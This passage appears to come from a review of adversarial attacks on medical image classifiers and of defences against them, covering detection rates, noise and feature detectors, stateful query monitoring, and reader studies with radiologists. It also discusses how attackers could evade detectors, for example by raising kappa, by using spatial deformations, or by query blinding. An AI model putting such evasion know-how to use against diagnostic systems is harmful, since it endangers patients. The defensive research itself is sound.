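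The researchers attacked three network designs with FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool, using chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs. On average, the detection method caught 94.8% of the attacked images and flagged 3.0% of the clean ones. A hospital that reads 300 X-rays a day would get about nine false alarms. The abstract's "99.8% ACC" appears to be the highest detection rate for any single combination (DeepFool on brain MRI with a ResNet), not an accuracy.

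These averages leave out failed attacks, which is reasonable because an attack that leaves the diagnosis unchanged does little harm. The paper also includes a harder test on all 624 X-rays in one test set, counting failed attacks and images that were misclassified before the attack. In that test, the detection rate fell to 86.1%.

The detector did worse on borderline images, according to a calculation from the same table. It caught 98.0% of the attacked versions of the 429 X-rays on which the network was originally within 0.2 of the correct answer. For another 28 X-rays, the network was originally only just correct, between 0.4 and 0.5 from the correct answer, and the detector caught about 15 of the attacked versions. Finlayson and colleagues had expected fraud to concentrate on borderline cases, so this small group matters more than its size suggests.

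Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska claim an "inability to craft an adaptive attack" in their conclusion, but they didn't try to craft one. They support the claim only by arguing that it is hard to make an attack that survives noise. Their tests made survival especially unlikely, because each attack stopped as soon as the label flipped, which left the images just across the decision boundary. A basic test of the claim would be the Carlini and Wagner attack with a higher kappa, which they describe as particularly difficult to detect but don't test.

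Pal and colleagues' results suggest that mildly disturbing an image doesn't always undo an attack. Smoothing the X-rays raised the AUROC of a multi-disease classifier under the Carlini and Wagner attack only from 0.508 to 0.512. Smoothing is different from adding noise, and AUROC can stay nearly the same even when individual answers change. Still, a detector that compared the classifier's answers before and after smoothing would probably have found little difference.

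### How detection differs between the three kinds of attack

Joel and colleagues' results suggest that the small change a minimum-norm attack makes should be harder to detect by its features. But the attack normally stops at the decision boundary, which should make it easier to detect by adding noise.

The only evidence on minimum-norm attacks in these detection studies comes from DeepFool. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska detected 95.4% of DeepFool images and 95.6% of PGD images. Detection worked best with noise of standard deviation 0.01 for DeepFool and 0.02 to 0.05 for the other attacks, probably because DeepFool changed the images less. None of these studies tested a detector against the original L2 version of the Carlini and Wagner attack. Yao and colleagues used a version that set kappa to the usual gap between the two highest logits, so it was designed to push images well past the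 decision boundary.

An attacker who raises kappa to evade the noise test has to shift the features further, which could make a feature detector more effective. Using both kinds of detector might therefore be harder to evade than using either alone. Testing this would require an attack that tries to evade both at once.

A spatial attack adds no separate layer of noise, because each new pixel value is a blend of values already in the image. Software that looks for an unnatural noise pattern would therefore have less to find. Xiao and colleagues found that blur undid stAdv less often than it undid the Carlini and Wagner attack. This supports the point only indirectly, because they measured how often blur restored the correct label, not how often software detected the attack.

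Feature detectors might still work against stAdv, because it follows the gradient of the same margin loss and Yao and colleagues' argument about the last layer applies to it too. A search over rotations doesn't follow the gradient. If the classifier was trained on rotated images, the features of a slightly turned X-ray may look normal. None of the medical detection studies above tested a flow field or a rotation search, so it is unclear how well their detectors would work against either.

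The operator of the software can also watch for the queries that a decision-based attack makes during its search. HopSkipJump sends thousands of nearly identical images, while X-rays of two different patients differ by many grey levels over large areas. The software could store a compact copy of every image it receives and raise an alarm when a new one closely matches many earlier ones.

Steven Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed this kind of monitoring in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. Their defence keeps a history of queries and looks for sequences that seem to be building an adversarial example. The paper also introduced query blinding, a class of attacks designed to evade such a defence by disguising the queries. Monitoring can therefore force an attacker to use a more complicated method, but it doesn't guarantee detection.

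Medical images would cause some false alarms of their own, because neighbouring slices of a CT scan look very similar and a hospital may resend an X-ray after a network fault. To reduce these, the software could group images by patient and examination, or compare whole scans instead of slices. If an attacker spread the queries over several accounts, the operator would have to compare images across customers, which privacy rules might make difficult. Li's tests of HopSkipJump and OPT on medical classifiers didn't measure how soon monitoring would detect the attacks or how often it would stop ordinary work.

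If an attacker has a private copy of the classifier or relies on transfer, the defender can examine only the finished image. HopSkipJump's changes averaged several grey levels in Li's tests, larger than the changes Joel and colleagues' best detectors usually caught. That suggests a detector could catch them, but their pattern differs from that of gradient attacks, so a detector trained only on BIM might miss them.

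### What people notice

People can detect an attack by noticing that the image looks wrong or by disagreeing with the software's diagnosis. Studies with human viewers have mostly tested the first.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether online viewers could spot stAdv's changes to everyday photographs. They showed each original next to its altered version for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. Viewers chose the altered one about 47% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart. A radiologist spends longer on an X-ray and knows what a rib's edge should look like, but normally has no unaltered copy beside it. The result could overstate or understate how often a doctor would notice a deformation.

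Pal and colleagues used structural similarity and LPIPS to measure how closely attacked chest X-rays resembled the originals. Structural similarity is 1 for identical images, while LPIPS, which compares the features a trained network extracts from each image, is 0.

| Attack | Structural similarity | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.516 | 0.805 |
| PGD | 0.812 | 0.608 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.849 | 0.240 |
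| Diffusion model | 0.908 | 0.167 |

The Carlini and Wagner images were closer to the originals than PGD's on both measures, especially LPIPS. This fits an attack designed to make small changes, although the gap depends on the settings of both attacks. On the single-disease task, the attack also lowered all three classifiers' AUROC at least as much as PGD did. Automatic scores like these can't show whether a radiologist would notice the difference, and Pal and colleagues reported a clinical reading only for the diffusion model's images.

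In that reading, the diagnosis changed for 4.1% of images on the task with one disease, atelectasis. According to the abstract, it stayed the same for 73.8% of images on the task with many diseases, so it changed for 26.2%. In those cases the attack may have altered the evidence of disease, so the classifier's new answer may not have been a mistake. Pal and colleagues seem to have used a single clinician, and they call for a larger study with several radiologists. They don't report how often the same clinician would change a diagnosis when reading an unaltered X-ray twice, so it is unclear how much of the 4.1% or 26.2% was ordinary variation.

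That study examined whether the diagnosis had changed, not whether the image looked manipulated. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, did ask about manipulation. They trained generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, to add cancerous tissue to normal mammograms or remove it from mammograms with cancer. Five breast imaging specialists, whose experience ranged from less than one year to 14 years, then labelled images "real", "fake" or "unsure".

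The specialists first looked at 100 real mammograms to get used to the reduced resolution. They then judged another 100 without being told that all were real, followed by 436 images, half of them fake. Next they studied 100 pairs of real and fake images with the differences marked, and then judged 440 new images, again half fake.

The five specialists identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes. They knew that some images might be fake, so they were probably more suspicious than they would be at work. They also mistook some real images for fakes. One recognised only 60% of the real images in the all-real set but 94% when half the images were fake. After studying the pairs, two of the five became significantly worse at recognising real images, and the other three didn't change significantly.

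Zhou and colleagues also tested diagnostic software on the altered images. Among images the software had originally classified correctly, its classification changed for 95.5% of those from which the network had removed signs of cancer and 65.5% of those to which the network had added them. Because the alterations remove or add the signs a doctor would look for, these images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The study measures how well people spot forged anatomy, so it can't show whether they would see the faint changes made by the Carlini and Wagner attack or HopSkipJump.

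Software seems to detect faint perturbations better than people do. Joel and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Shi, Peng and colleagues in which an SVM detector greatly outperformed human specialists on chest X-rays and retinal photographs.

Doctors may still catch the attack by its effect. If an X-ray clearly shows an effusion and the software reports none, a radiologist who reads the image will notice the error. Zhou and colleagues expect this to expose many attacks that add faint noise. But the disagreement wouldn't reveal the cause, because a classifier that is 94% accurate makes about 18 ordinary errors in a day of 300 X-rays, and an attacked image would look like another of these.
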